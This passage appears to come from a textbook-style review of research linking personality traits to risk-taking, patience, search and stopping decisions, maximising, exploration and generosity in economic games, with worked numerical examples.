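| Sample | Paid | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
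|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-taking** | | | | | | |
| 489 students | Yes | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| About 1,000 German adults | Yes | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| 14,243 German adults | No | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.26 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| About 6,500 British adults | No | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| **Patience** | | | | | | |
| 489 students | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
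| About 1,000 German adults | Yes | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 14,243 German adults | No | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| About 4,000 British adults | No | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

The largest correlation with a paid choice was 0.14, between openness and risk-taking. Of every 100 people above the median for openness, only about 54 would be above the median for risk-taking, and among the students the relationship disappeared. Conscientiousness was almost unrelated to willingness to wait for money. Becker and colleagues also checked for curved relationships, since a correlation would miss a trait that led to caution at both extremes, but found little sign of them.

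The self-ratings correlate more strongly with the Big Five, partly because the questions overlap with those in personality tests. The British patience scale asks people whether they can motivate themselves to achieve long-term goals, which is close to asking whether they are conscientious. The German survey asks whether they are generally impatient or always show great patience. Agreeable people may say they are patient because they are thinking of how they behave in slow queues or with small children, so their answers may be a poor guide to whether they would choose £77 today or £100 next month.

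Other studies of paid choices also found weak links or none. Becker and colleagues cite a study of 1,065 trainee truck drivers in the United States in which every correlation was below 0.1. *Religion, personality, or none of them?* (Bessey, 2024) found no effect of the Big Five on risk-taking, patience or aversion to losses among 110 students at Californian colleges, though a sample this size would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. By contrast, in *Personality traits and investor profile analysis* (De Bortoli, da Costa and colleagues, 2019), 124 Brazilian students made simulated investments, and those high in openness took more risk.

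The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Jagelka's *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?* (2024). His model allows a person's preferences to vary from one choice to the next. Max might refuse a gamble in one row and accept a similar one in the next, although his average θ is quite stable. Jagelka estimated people's average preferences and how consistently they choose, and related both to cognitive ability and personality. Cognitive ability and three of the Big Five traits explained up to 60 per cent of the variation in average risk and time preferences. In his 2020 working paper, Jagelka describes careful modelling of the randomness as crucial to finding the link.

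In the Bonn data, the Big Five explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in any preference. Measurement error could account for much of the gap between this and Jagelka's estimate of 60 per cent. A typical risk task has a reliability of about 0.25, according to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If traits explained 60 per cent of the variation in people's true preferences, perfect measures of those traits would explain only 15 per cent (0.6 × 0.25) of the variation in scores on such a task. With a trait reliability of 0.7, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. But Jagelka's estimate includes the contribution of cognitive ability, and it depends on his model being right about which differences between choices are random. The estimate is good evidence that simple correlations understate the link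 between personality and preferences, but weaker evidence that personality explains most of the variation in preferences.

Becker and colleagues also compared how well preferences and personality traits predict health, life satisfaction, earnings, unemployment and education. Each set did about equally well alone, and using both explained about 60 per cent more variation than using one, which led them to conclude that preferences and traits are complementary. However, this analysis used the self-rated preferences of the 14,243 Germans and a personality questionnaire with only three questions per trait. Adding some narrower personality traits might also have improved the predictions. The analysis therefore shows that the Big Five miss something useful for predicting these outcomes, but it doesn't show that choices between lotteries would measure what is missing.

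### Why questionnaires and choices disagree

The self-ratings and paid choices in the table relate to the Big Five quite differently, although they are supposed to measure the same preferences. The two kinds of measure correlate only weakly when the same people complete both. Bagaïni and colleagues combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The measures included questions about willingness to take risks, questions about how often people do risky things such as drinking or smoking, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less. By one common standard, given in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, measures of the same thing should correlate at least 0.5.

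One explanation is that the tasks are noisy. Craig Hedge and colleagues argued in 2018 that a task can work well in experiments because nearly everyone responds to it the same way, but that this makes it bad at ranking people. If people's true scores are close together, small random errors determine their order. Ayse Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues found in 2019 that tasks meant to measure self-regulation gave much less repeatable scores than questionnaires did.

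To check how much noise explains, we can calculate how strongly two measures would correlate if they differed only in their random errors. Applied to the average reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues report, the attenuation formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and 0.25 for tasks.

| Pair of measures | Ceiling | Average correlation found |
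|---|---|---|
| Two questions about willingness | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Two questions about frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A question about willingness and a task | 0.39 | About 0.1 or less |

Scores on different tasks correlate nearly as strongly as their noise allows, but they correlate with answers to questions about willingness only about a quarter as strongly as they could. Noise therefore explains much of why scores on one task poorly predict scores on another, but it can't by itself explain why task scores differ from questionnaire answers. The calculation is rough because it uses averages for very different measures, and because people who do two tasks on the same day may be in the same mood for both.

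Bagaïni and colleagues tested the same explanation by examining what predicted the agreement between two measures. Reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement, compared with 7.5 per cent for whether the measures were of the same kind and 11.2 per cent for whether they concerned the same area of life. The analysis probably understates the role of noise, because nearly all the tasks were unreliable and some of the effect of unreliability may have been counted as an effect of the kind of measure. Still, like the table, the result suggests that more reliable tasks alone wouldn't close the gap.

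Questionnaires and tasks may measure different things. When Owen says how willing he is to take risks, he probably thinks back over years of decisions about jobs, roads and relationships. In a lottery task, he makes a few choices about small sums with stated odds. Kyllonen and Kell make a similar distinction between what people typically do and what they do at their best. In one meta-analysis they cite, typical and maximum performance in the same job correlated at only 0.42.

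A lottery task may also measure how well people handle numbers. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In tasks, there was no correlation on average, but the results varied widely depending on how the choices were set up. This could happen if some people find the sums confusing and choose at random. Whatever their attitude to risk, they would look like risk-takers in a task where most people take the safe option and cautious in one where most people gamble.

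Preferences could also be specific to one area of life, so that someone who smokes every day may drive very carefully. The best evidence for this comes from the questions about frequency, which were about as reliable as the questions about willingness but correlated with each other only half as strongly.

People may still have a general attitude to risk. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that when Renato Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures in 2017, the correlations were low, averaging between 0.08 and 0.20 within each kind of measure and between 0.03 and 0.13 across kinds. But when they analysed all the measures together, they found a general factor. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that it captured 61 per cent of the variance that the factors explained, which is a smaller share of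 the total variance. Combining many weak measures produced a stable one, as scores on this factor correlated 0.85 among 109 people tested again after six months. Seven narrower factors covered areas such as health, finance, recreation and traffic, and one was specific to choices between lotteries. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* notes that Frey and colleagues still found a substantial gap between tasks and questionnaires.

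### The climber with full insurance

Marta spends every summer climbing in the Alps and buys the fullest insurance she can get for her house, car and luggage. In Frey's terms, she seems to take recreational risks and avoid financial ones.

Noise is a poor explanation of her behaviour, because she has climbed for twenty summers and renewed her insurance every January.

The curvature of Marta's utility function can explain why she buys insurance. Suppose she has £100,000, including her house, and a 10 per cent chance of a fire that would leave her with £25,000. Her average loss is £7,500. If her θ is 0.5, her expected utility without insurance equals the utility of having £90,250 for certain, so she would pay up to £9,750 for full cover. Someone with a θ of 1 would pay no more than £7,500. But this calculation covers only money, so we can't infer from it how much Marta values a morning on a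 ridge or how likely she thinks she is to fall.

Her behaviour therefore doesn't show that her attitude to risk differs between climbing and buying insurance. She could dislike risk everywhere and still climb, if she loves climbing enough or trusts her ropes. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz found some support for this kind of explanation in 2002. People's willingness to take risks differed greatly between areas of life, but the differences seemed to come mostly from how risky and how rewarding people thought each activity was, not from their attitude to the risk they perceived.

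To find out which explanation is right, we could show Marta the accident figures for her favourite routes. If she climbs because she underestimates the danger, she should switch to easier ones. If she likes physical risk itself, she may not care about the figures, and paragliding should tempt her too. If she just loves mountains, she should be happy to take a safer route to the same view. Her choices in a paid lottery would be a poor test of these explanations. They might predict whether she insures her luggage, but asking her about several financial decisions would predict even that better.

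The explanation that different measures capture different constructs matters more when we ask Marta to describe herself. If she thinks of her summers, she may call herself a risk-taker, then take the safe option in every lottery. Neither her description nor her choices need be mistaken. Asking how much risk she likes is usually too broad to predict what she'll do. It helps to ask what she could lose, how likely she thinks the loss is, and what she gets in return.

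### Dread and savouring

The formulas for risk and delay leave out how people feel while they wait. In an experiment by George Loewenstein, people would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for one tomorrow, and more to avoid an electric shock in a year than one in three days. With any positive discount rate k, they should pay less in both cases when the event is later. Loewenstein proposed that people enjoy looking forward to the kiss and would suffer a year of dreading the shock.

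Dawson and Johnson propose that savouring and dread link risk preferences with time preferences. Suppose Nadia can toss a coin to win or lose £100, but won't learn the result for three months. If she considers only the money and isn't averse to losses, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 to her. Suppose also that each month of looking forward to an outcome adds 5 per cent of its value. Over three months, savouring the possible win adds 0.05 × 3 × 50 = 7.5 to the value of the toss. If dread is twice as strong as savouring, dreading the possible loss subtracts 15. The toss is then worth −7.5, and Nadia would pay £7.50 to avoid it.

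Dread also makes her impatient. If the same toss took place today, she would not have to wait, so she could accept a smaller prize. A win of £85 would make the immediate toss as good as the delayed one, since 0.5 × 85 − 0.5 × 100 = −7.5. Her tendency to dread losses more than she savours gains would therefore make her both more cautious and more impatient.

To measure this tendency, Dawson and Johnson used 17 years of a British household survey, with 125,026 observations of 13,969 people. Each year, participants answered 12 questions about their mental well-being and said whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time. In years when people expected to be worse off, their well-being was 0.58 points lower on a 36-point scale than in years when they expected no change. When they expected to be better off, it was only 0.09 points higher. Dread was therefore about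 six times as strong as savouring. Actually becoming worse off had about twice the effect of becoming better off, so ordinary aversion to losses doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

People with a larger gap between dread and savouring later described themselves as less willing to take risks and less able to delay gratification, but the effects were small. The predicted difference between someone two standard deviations below the average gap and someone two above it was about half a point on a ten-point risk scale and about four points on a 100-point patience scale.

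People high in neuroticism also tend to have a larger gap (a correlation of 0.25), so the study tested whether dread predicts anything that the Big Five do not. After controlling for age, sex and the Big Five, the link between dread and risk-taking shrank to about a third of its original size. It was no longer statistically significant after also controlling for people's reactions to actual gains and losses. The link with patience shrank by about 40 per cent but remained significant in every version of the analysis.

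Dawson and Johnson suggest that dread may be one way neuroticism affects people's choices. But if neurotic people avoided risks only because they dread losses, dread should have kept its link with risk-taking and neuroticism should have lost its own, and the study found nearly the opposite. This may be because it measured dread less well. It asked people about neuroticism directly but had to estimate each person's dread from an average of about nine yearly answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether dread matters a lot to risk-taking or hardly at all.

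The remaining link with patience is more interesting, but both outcomes were measured by questionnaire, and the patience scale includes items about healthy eating and considering other people. A bad year could also lower someone's well-being and make her gloomy about money, and that gloom would look like dread. The theory was meant to explain why cautious people are impatient, but willingness to take risks and patience correlated only 0.05 in this sample. If dread were the only connection between them, its correlations with the two (−0.08 and −0.11) would produce a correlation of about 0.01.

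Researchers could test the theory more directly by offering people a coin toss to win or lose £20, either today or in a month, with payment straight after the toss. Ordinary discounting reduces the weight of distant gains and losses alike, so people who dislike the toss today should mind it less when it is a month away. But people with strong dread should mind it more, because they would have a month to think about losing.

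## How long people search and deliberate before deciding

People usually have to find their options and decide when to stop looking, whereas lottery tasks and lists of payments present the options at the start.

People can take equally long to decide for different reasons, so timing their decisions isn't always enough to tell which trait is involved. Suppose four people need a flat. Owen spends three weeks reading about neighbourhoods and tenancy law because he finds them interesting, which suggests a high need for cognition. Clara spends three weeks viewing flats because she wants the best one, which suggests maximising. Nadia finds a flat she likes on the second day but then spends three weeks unable to sign the lease, which suggests indecisiveness. Sam signs for the first flat he sees and only later discovers that the heating doesn't work, which suggests impulsivity.

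### Four tendencies and their questionnaires

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. To measure it, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty wrote 45 questionnaire items and kept the 34 that distinguished university teachers from assembly-line workers. The two groups also differ in schooling, so the items may partly measure education. A later 18-item version correlates 0.95 with the 34-item version, according to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* notes that studies disagree about how closely need for cognition is related to intelligence. Among the Big Five traits, need for cognition is closest to openness, especially the aspect that DeYoung calls intellect.

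People who enjoy thinking, described as high in need for cognition, may ask better questions before deciding, though they don't necessarily search for longer. In an experiment reported in *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand*, participants could ask about parts of a payoff before choosing. They tended to ask about the most valuable parts, even when asking about other parts would have revealed more about the total. People high in need for cognition gave more attention to how informative a question was, and extraverts gave less.

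Maximising means trying to get the best option. In the 1950s Herbert Simon described an alternative, satisficing, which means setting a threshold and taking the first option that exceeds it. Ruth did something similar when she decided her grant application was good enough and sent it. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used answers from 1,747 people to turn Simon's distinction into a 13-item questionnaire. One item asks whether people check other radio stations even when they are fairly satisfied with the current one. When 102 students took the questionnaire four times over nine months, their first scores correlated between 0.73 and 0.82 with their later ones, so maximising seems stable enough to be a trait. Its relationship with neuroticism is unclear, because the correlation of 0.16 came from only 100 students and the true figure could be anything from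 about zero to 0.35.

Indecisiveness is difficulty committing to an option, even with enough information. Researchers measure it with questionnaires in which people report, for example, whether they put off decisions. Indecisive people tend to be high in neuroticism, which fits DeYoung's view that people high in withdrawal hesitate when they are uncertain. Nadia still wants a flat and even knows which one, so she hasn't abandoned her goal.

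Impulsivity is acting without forethought. A widely used questionnaire, the UPPS-P, divides it into acting rashly when upset, acting rashly when excited, failing to think ahead, failing to finish things, and seeking thrills. Kasey Creswell and colleagues analysed impulsivity questionnaires and found three factors, corresponding to neuroticism, extraversion and low conscientiousness. Sam may have signed because he was panicking about having nowhere to live, because the balcony excited him, or because he rarely thinks ahead. Some researchers also use the word for an unwillingness to wait for a larger reward, which is closer to a high discount rate than to Sam's problem. *Linking Cognitive Measures of Response Inhibition and Reward Sensitivity to Trait Impulsivity* (Jauregi, Kessler and Hassel, 2018) calls this reward-delay impulsivity and distinguishes it from responding too quickly.

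### When to stop looking

Suppose the flats that Clara views are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and each viewing costs her 2 in time and bus fares. If she has found one worth x, the next will be better with a chance of (100 − x) / 100, and when it is better, it will be better by (100 − x) / 2 on average. The expected gain from one more viewing is therefore

(100 − x)² / 200

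At x = 80 this equals 2, the cost of the viewing, so she should keep looking if her best flat is worth less than 80 and take it if it is worth more. The table compares this rule with others.

| Accepts anything above | Average viewings | Average value of the flat | Value minus viewing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

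If Clara holds out for 95, she gets a better flat than someone who accepts 80, but she spends 40 on viewings and does worse overall than someone who takes anything above 50. The best rule in the table is also a satisficing rule. Simon thought people satisfice because they can't examine and compare everything, but here even someone who could calculate perfectly would satisfice, because viewings cost something.

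Holding out for 95 can be right for Clara. If she enjoys seeing other people's homes, a viewing might cost her only 0.125, which would make 95 the right threshold. It would also be right if the cost stayed at 2 but each point of quality mattered 16 times as much to her. These are preferences, so showing her the table wouldn't give her a reason to change. But she might hold out for 95 because she wrongly believes that some flats are worth as much as 117. She would then be applying the right rule to bad information, and should lower her threshold after enough viewings. Another possible mistake is to think only about the flat and forget the cost of the search.

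Keeping high standards is harder to justify when there is a deadline. Suppose Clara can't return to a flat she has refused, and must take the last one she sees. With two viewings left, she should accept any flat she rates above 60, and with one left, any flat above 48. Even if viewings were free, these figures would rise only to 62.5 and 50.

### Do maximisers do better and feel worse?

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed students at 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. In November 2001, 548 students answered questions from the maximising scale, and the researchers surveyed them again in February and May. Among those who had accepted jobs, maximisers' starting salaries averaged $44,515, compared with $37,085 for satisficers. Yet maximisers were less satisfied with their jobs (7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point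 scale) and felt worse throughout the search.

The salary difference remained after the researchers controlled for university rank, grades, subject and other factors. However, the analysis covered little more than a hundred students, and maximisers may have differed in unmeasured ways. They didn't get significantly more interviews or offers, but they relied more on outside guidance, such as company rankings, family advice and comparisons with classmates, which partly accounted for their higher pay. Perhaps they chose jobs that look good to other people, which could explain both the higher salaries and the lower satisfaction.

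The salaries reflect what maximisers found but not the effort and expense of searching. An extra $7,430 a year would cover the expense of many applications. If maximising caused the difference, these students may have been right to search as they did, even though they didn't enjoy it.

The wider evidence that maximisers are unhappy depends on what the questionnaire measures. In the original samples, scores correlated −0.25 with happiness, 0.34 with depression and 0.52 with a tendency to feel regret. But the items cover looking for alternatives, finding it hard to choose, and having high standards. The three items on high standards correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the rest of the scale, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for the others. Someone could therefore score high mainly because they often change channels and find it hard to buy presents.

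If the items about difficulty in choosing produce the link between maximising and unhappiness, then the link is really about indecisiveness. Schwartz and colleagues' data give this some support. Among 220 people at a railway station, maximising correlated negatively with happiness, while perfectionism, which also involves high standards, had a slight positive correlation (0.12, not statistically significant). Later researchers who measured the desire for the best outcome more directly found that maximisers may not be as unhappy as first thought. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* defines maximising as the goal of making the best choice, which makes difficulty in choosing a separate matter. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* compares three of the competing scales.

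Maximisers might also be unhappy because they make bad decisions. *Maximizers versus satisficers* found that people with high maximising scores were more likely to avoid decisions and depend on others to make them. They were also more likely to decide on the spur of the moment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they examine every option. They reported worse life outcomes too. Tests of decision-making competence, such as whether people can apply a rule correctly or know how much they know, explained little of this. So high scorers probably aren't just bad at reasoning, and the scale seems to measure several ways of deciding.

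### Assessing and moving

E. Tory Higgins and Arie Kruglanski's theory of regulatory mode distinguishes assessment from locomotion. People high in assessment want to compare the options and make the right choice, while people high in locomotion want to get moving. The two have separate scales, so someone can be high in both, and might compare flats carefully and then sign a lease the same afternoon. In 2011 Antonio Pierro and colleagues found that people high in assessment procrastinated more and those high in locomotion less.

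Locomotion could be a reason to search less. If Clara hated being stuck between homes, each further viewing might cost her 8 instead of 2. Her best threshold would then be 60, which she would reach after 2.5 viewings on average. She would end up with a worse flat, but continuing to look would be a mistake.

How people choose may also affect how much they value what they chose. Tamar Avnet and Higgins found in 2003 that people would pay more for the same book light when they had chosen it by a method that suited their mode. Someone high in locomotion who has to compare every feature of every flat may therefore be less pleased with the one she picks than if she had ruled the others out quickly.

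### How much evidence people want before a quick choice

Deliberation can also last less than a second, as when a driver decides whether a shape in the fog is a cyclist. Psychologists often model such choices as a build-up of evidence. Suppose each clue points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and the driver decides once one answer is ahead by k clues. The chance of being right is

1 / (1 + (0.4 / 0.6)^k)

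| Lead required (k) | Average number of clues | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% |
| 5 | 19 | 88% |

The required lead is the driver's decision threshold. A more cautious driver has a higher threshold, so she makes fewer errors but takes much longer to decide.

The best-known model of this kind is Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, in which evidence arrives continuously. *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* describes its three main quantities: the drift rate (how quickly evidence builds up), the boundary separation (how much evidence the person requires) and the non-decision time (the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the key). Researchers estimate these from people's speed and errors together, because speed alone is misleading. If 70 per cent of clues were right, a driver who required a lead of only 2 would need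 three or four clues on average and be right 84 per cent of the time. She would be faster and more accurate than the driver with a lead of 3 in the table, though less cautious.

If impulsive people act on too little evidence, they should have low decision thresholds. In *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2020) compared thresholds in reaction-time tasks with scores on the UPPS-P impulsivity questionnaire. The average correlations were practically zero, between −0.02 and −0.04.

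Measurement noise is unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship. If the threshold had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, a true correlation of −0.3 would still appear as about −0.19. People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. In *Slow and steady* (Hedge, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), participants did two tasks in two sessions four weeks apart, with instructions that sometimes stressed speed. How much people adjusted their thresholds was moderately reliable and correlated between the tasks.

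The two measures more likely concern different behaviour, as they seem to with risk. The questionnaire covers what people do when they are upset or tempted, and responding to an arrow on a screen involves little temptation. Creswell and colleagues also found little or no relationship between impulsivity questionnaires and four behavioural tasks. The questionnaires had medium to large associations with externalising problems, such as aggression and drug use, while the tasks had small ones or none. Sam's questionnaire answers would probably predict whether he will sign another bad lease better than his reaction times would.

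### Openness and exploration

Someone who has found a good restaurant can return to it or try another. Psychologists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration. They often study this decision with bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like slot machines. One would expect people high in openness to explore more.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave 236 people three bandit tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They estimated how strongly people's choices followed the payoffs they expected, and how much people sought out options they knew little about. Openness had no significant correlation with either (−0.13 and −0.01). Working memory correlated 0.37 with following expected payoffs and 0.16 with seeking out little-known options,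 so some apparent differences in exploration may be differences in how well people keep track of payoffs.

These tasks may not give open people much reason to explore. Participants mostly avoided the options they knew little about, and in one of the three tasks, trying the less familiar option never changed which one looked best. Curiosity about a slot machine is also rather different from curiosity about a new city.

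People may not have a general tendency to explore that openness could predict. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five exploration tasks and four questionnaires. Scores on each task were fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.69, but most of the tasks hardly correlated with each other or with the questionnaires. An earlier study by Bettina von Helversen and colleagues, described in *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search*, also found no single exploration factor across a fishing game, a job applicant selection task and a bandit task.

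In the task most like Clara's search, people opened boxes until they were ready to stop. Anvari and colleagues found no clear link between the number of boxes people opened and their scores on a maximising questionnaire, although they couldn't rule out a correlation of 0.2. Witte and colleagues suggest that deciding when to stop searching may differ from choosing between familiar and unfamiliar options. Their three bandit tasks were more alike, and the correlations between tasks in how often people switched options ranged from 0.36 to 0.49.

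Narrower traits may predict information seeking better than openness does. In *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024) report that some curiosity traits predict how people seek information across tasks. But in *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, people's behaviour in an information-seeking task was at best weakly related to their trait scores. One reason for the difference could be that people are curious about particular things. Someone might read about tenancy law for three weeks but have no interest in what is inside a box in an experiment.

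## Weighing one's own interests against other people's

Clara's flat and Marta's insurance mostly concern Clara and Marta. Many other choices affect someone else as well, and people differ in how much that matters to them. Economists call a preference about what other people get a social preference. The simplest model gives each option the value

own payoff + w × other person's payoff

where w is the weight someone puts on the other person. Suppose Tom can pay £4 to give a colleague £10. This changes the value by 10w − 4, so he pays only if his w is above 0.4. If w is 0 he cares only about himself, and if it is negative he would pay to make the colleague worse off.

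### What a single weight leaves out

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum such as £10 with a stranger, who has to accept the result. Every pound Tom gives away costs him 1 and is worth w to him, so under the rule he should keep everything if w is below 1 and give everything away if it is above 1. Many players do neither. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) cites figures in which up to half of players keep all the money, a quarter split it equally, and fewer than 5 per cent give away more than half.

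The equal splitters seem to care about fairness. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike gaps between payoffs. Suppose each pound by which Tom is ahead bothers him as much as losing β pounds. Giving away £1 narrows the gap by £2, which is worth 2β pounds to him, so if β is above 0.5, he gives until the shares are equal.

The rule also leaves out what the other person has done. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. If someone offers Tom £2 and keeps £8, accepting is worth 2 + 8w, so under the rule he should refuse only if his w is below −0.25. But a person who gives generously in the dictator game may refuse £2, because a stingy offer has lowered his concern for the person who made it or because he hates getting less than the other player.

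Expectations matter in the trust game. The first player sends money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If Tom expects to get £15 back from the £10 he sends, he should send it even if his w is 0.

Finally, people care what others think of them. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people leave a $10 dictator game with $9, in which case the other person got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third left. Someone who cared only about payoffs would never do this, however much weight they gave the other person's, because they could have stayed and kept all $10. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient would not have found out about the game anyway.

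### What each game allows a trait to express

In a public goods game, suppose four people have £10 each and can put any of it into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each pound Priya contributes returns 50p to her and gives 50p to each of the other three. By the rule, she should contribute if 0.5 + 1.5w is more than 1, which means her w must be above a third. In practice, her contribution will probably also depend on what she thinks the others will do.

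These games differ in which traits they let people express. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, identify four relevant features of a situation: whether someone can exploit another person, whether they can respond to what that person did, whether their short-term and long-term interests conflict, and whether they depend on someone whose behaviour they can't yet see. They combined 770 studies with about 152,000 participants to test whether these features predict which traits matter in which situations.

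Two traits in the HEXACO model have similar definitions. Honesty-humility means cooperating with people one could safely exploit, so it should matter most when someone has power over a stranger. Agreeableness means cooperating with people who may be exploiting oneself, so it should matter most when a stranger has just treated someone badly. Agreeableness in the Big Five covers some of both. The table gives the traits' correlations with generous or cooperative choices, corrected for errors in measuring the traits.

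| Decision | What the player can do | Honesty-humility | Agreeableness (HEXACO) | Agreeableness (Big Five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money in the dictator game | Exploit someone who can't respond | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Making an ultimatum offer | Exploit someone who can refuse | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Answering an ultimatum offer | Forgive or punish a low offer | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Sending money in the trust game | Rely on a stranger | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
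| Returning money in the trust game | Keep what someone entrusted to them | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Public goods game and similar dilemmas | Benefit from others' contributions without contributing | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

As predicted, honesty-humility mattered most when players could exploit someone who could not respond, less when the other person could respond, and hardly at all when there was nobody to exploit. The type of game accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between studies in how strongly the trait correlated with behaviour. Honesty-humility, Big Five agreeableness and similar traits also correlated more strongly with cooperation in dilemmas where exploiting others was more tempting.

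The prediction for HEXACO agreeableness had little support. Its correlation was highest for people responding to an ultimatum offer, as expected, but the differences between games were small enough to be due to chance. Forgivingness, a narrower trait, had its highest correlation (0.16) in the dictator game, even though players in that game have nothing to forgive. So there is good evidence that reluctance to exploit people is a distinct tendency, but these games provide little evidence that readiness to forgive them is also a distinct tendency.

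When Thielmann and colleagues averaged over all the games, the correlation was 0.20 for honesty-humility, 0.12 for Big Five agreeableness, 0.07 for openness and practically zero for the other three Big Five traits. *Personality and prosocial behavior*, a smaller analysis of 15 experiments that Kline and colleagues published in 2019, had found correlations for the same two Big Five traits. The highest correlation, 0.26, was for social value orientation, which is nearly a measure of w. But researchers usually measure social value orientation by asking people how they would divide imaginary sums with a stranger, so its correlation with how they divide real sums is not surprising.

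### Fairness, manners and compassion

In the dictator game, an equal split could come from fairness, kindness or good manners. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these by adding a "generosity game", in which the player always gets $5 and chooses how much the partner gets, from $0 to $10. Because giving more costs the player nothing, anyone with a w above 0 should choose $10, while someone who mainly wants equality should choose $5.

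Participants played each game three times. In one version, they knew nothing about their partner. In another, the partner had helped them by passing up an option that would have left them with nothing. In the third, the partner had hurt them by passing up an option that would have paid them more than they could now get. In the first study, 304 people made hypothetical choices, and in the second, 256 people played for money.

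Honesty-humility had correlations of 0.21 to 0.31 with giving in the paid dictator games, but −0.08 to −0.02 in the paid generosity games. The imaginary games showed the same pattern. With other effects set aside, honesty-humility explained 7% of the variation in giving in the imaginary dictator games and 10% in the paid ones (partial eta squared of 0.07 and 0.10).

The difference came mostly from people low in honesty-humility. They kept more for themselves when giving was costly, but were as generous as anyone else when giving was free. Their w in the rule seems to be small but above zero. A person with a w of 0.1 would keep all the money in the dictator game but give the partner the full $10 in the generosity game. So someone who exploits others for their own gain doesn't necessarily wish them harm.

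When both aspects of Big Five agreeableness, politeness and compassion, were in the analysis, only politeness predicted giving across all six paid games (partial eta squared 0.07, against 0.01 for compassion). With politeness held constant, more compassionate people gave slightly less in the generosity games (0.03). I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because it was unexpected and did not appear in the imaginary games. Politeness predicted giving in both studies, although in the first the effect was weaker (0.02) and emerged only after the researchers controlled for gender.

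HEXACO agreeableness correlated between 0.15 and 0.18 with giving in the imaginary generosity games, but the correlation disappeared when the games were paid. The study was also a poor test of forgiveness because the average player didn't retaliate, so forgiving people had little opportunity to differ from others by holding back. In the paid dictator games, participants gave an average of 3.2 points out of 10 to an unknown partner, 3.7 to one who had helped them and 3.3 to one who had hurt them.

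### When people meet again

If the same players meet repeatedly, even a selfish person may have a reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting. But suppose each round has a three in four chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until betrayed and never again after that. Cooperating throughout then brings an average of 4 × 3 = 12 points, while defecting from the start brings 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. To get the higher total, a player has to recognise that cooperation brings more over the whole game and keep cooperating when defecting would bring 5 points immediately.

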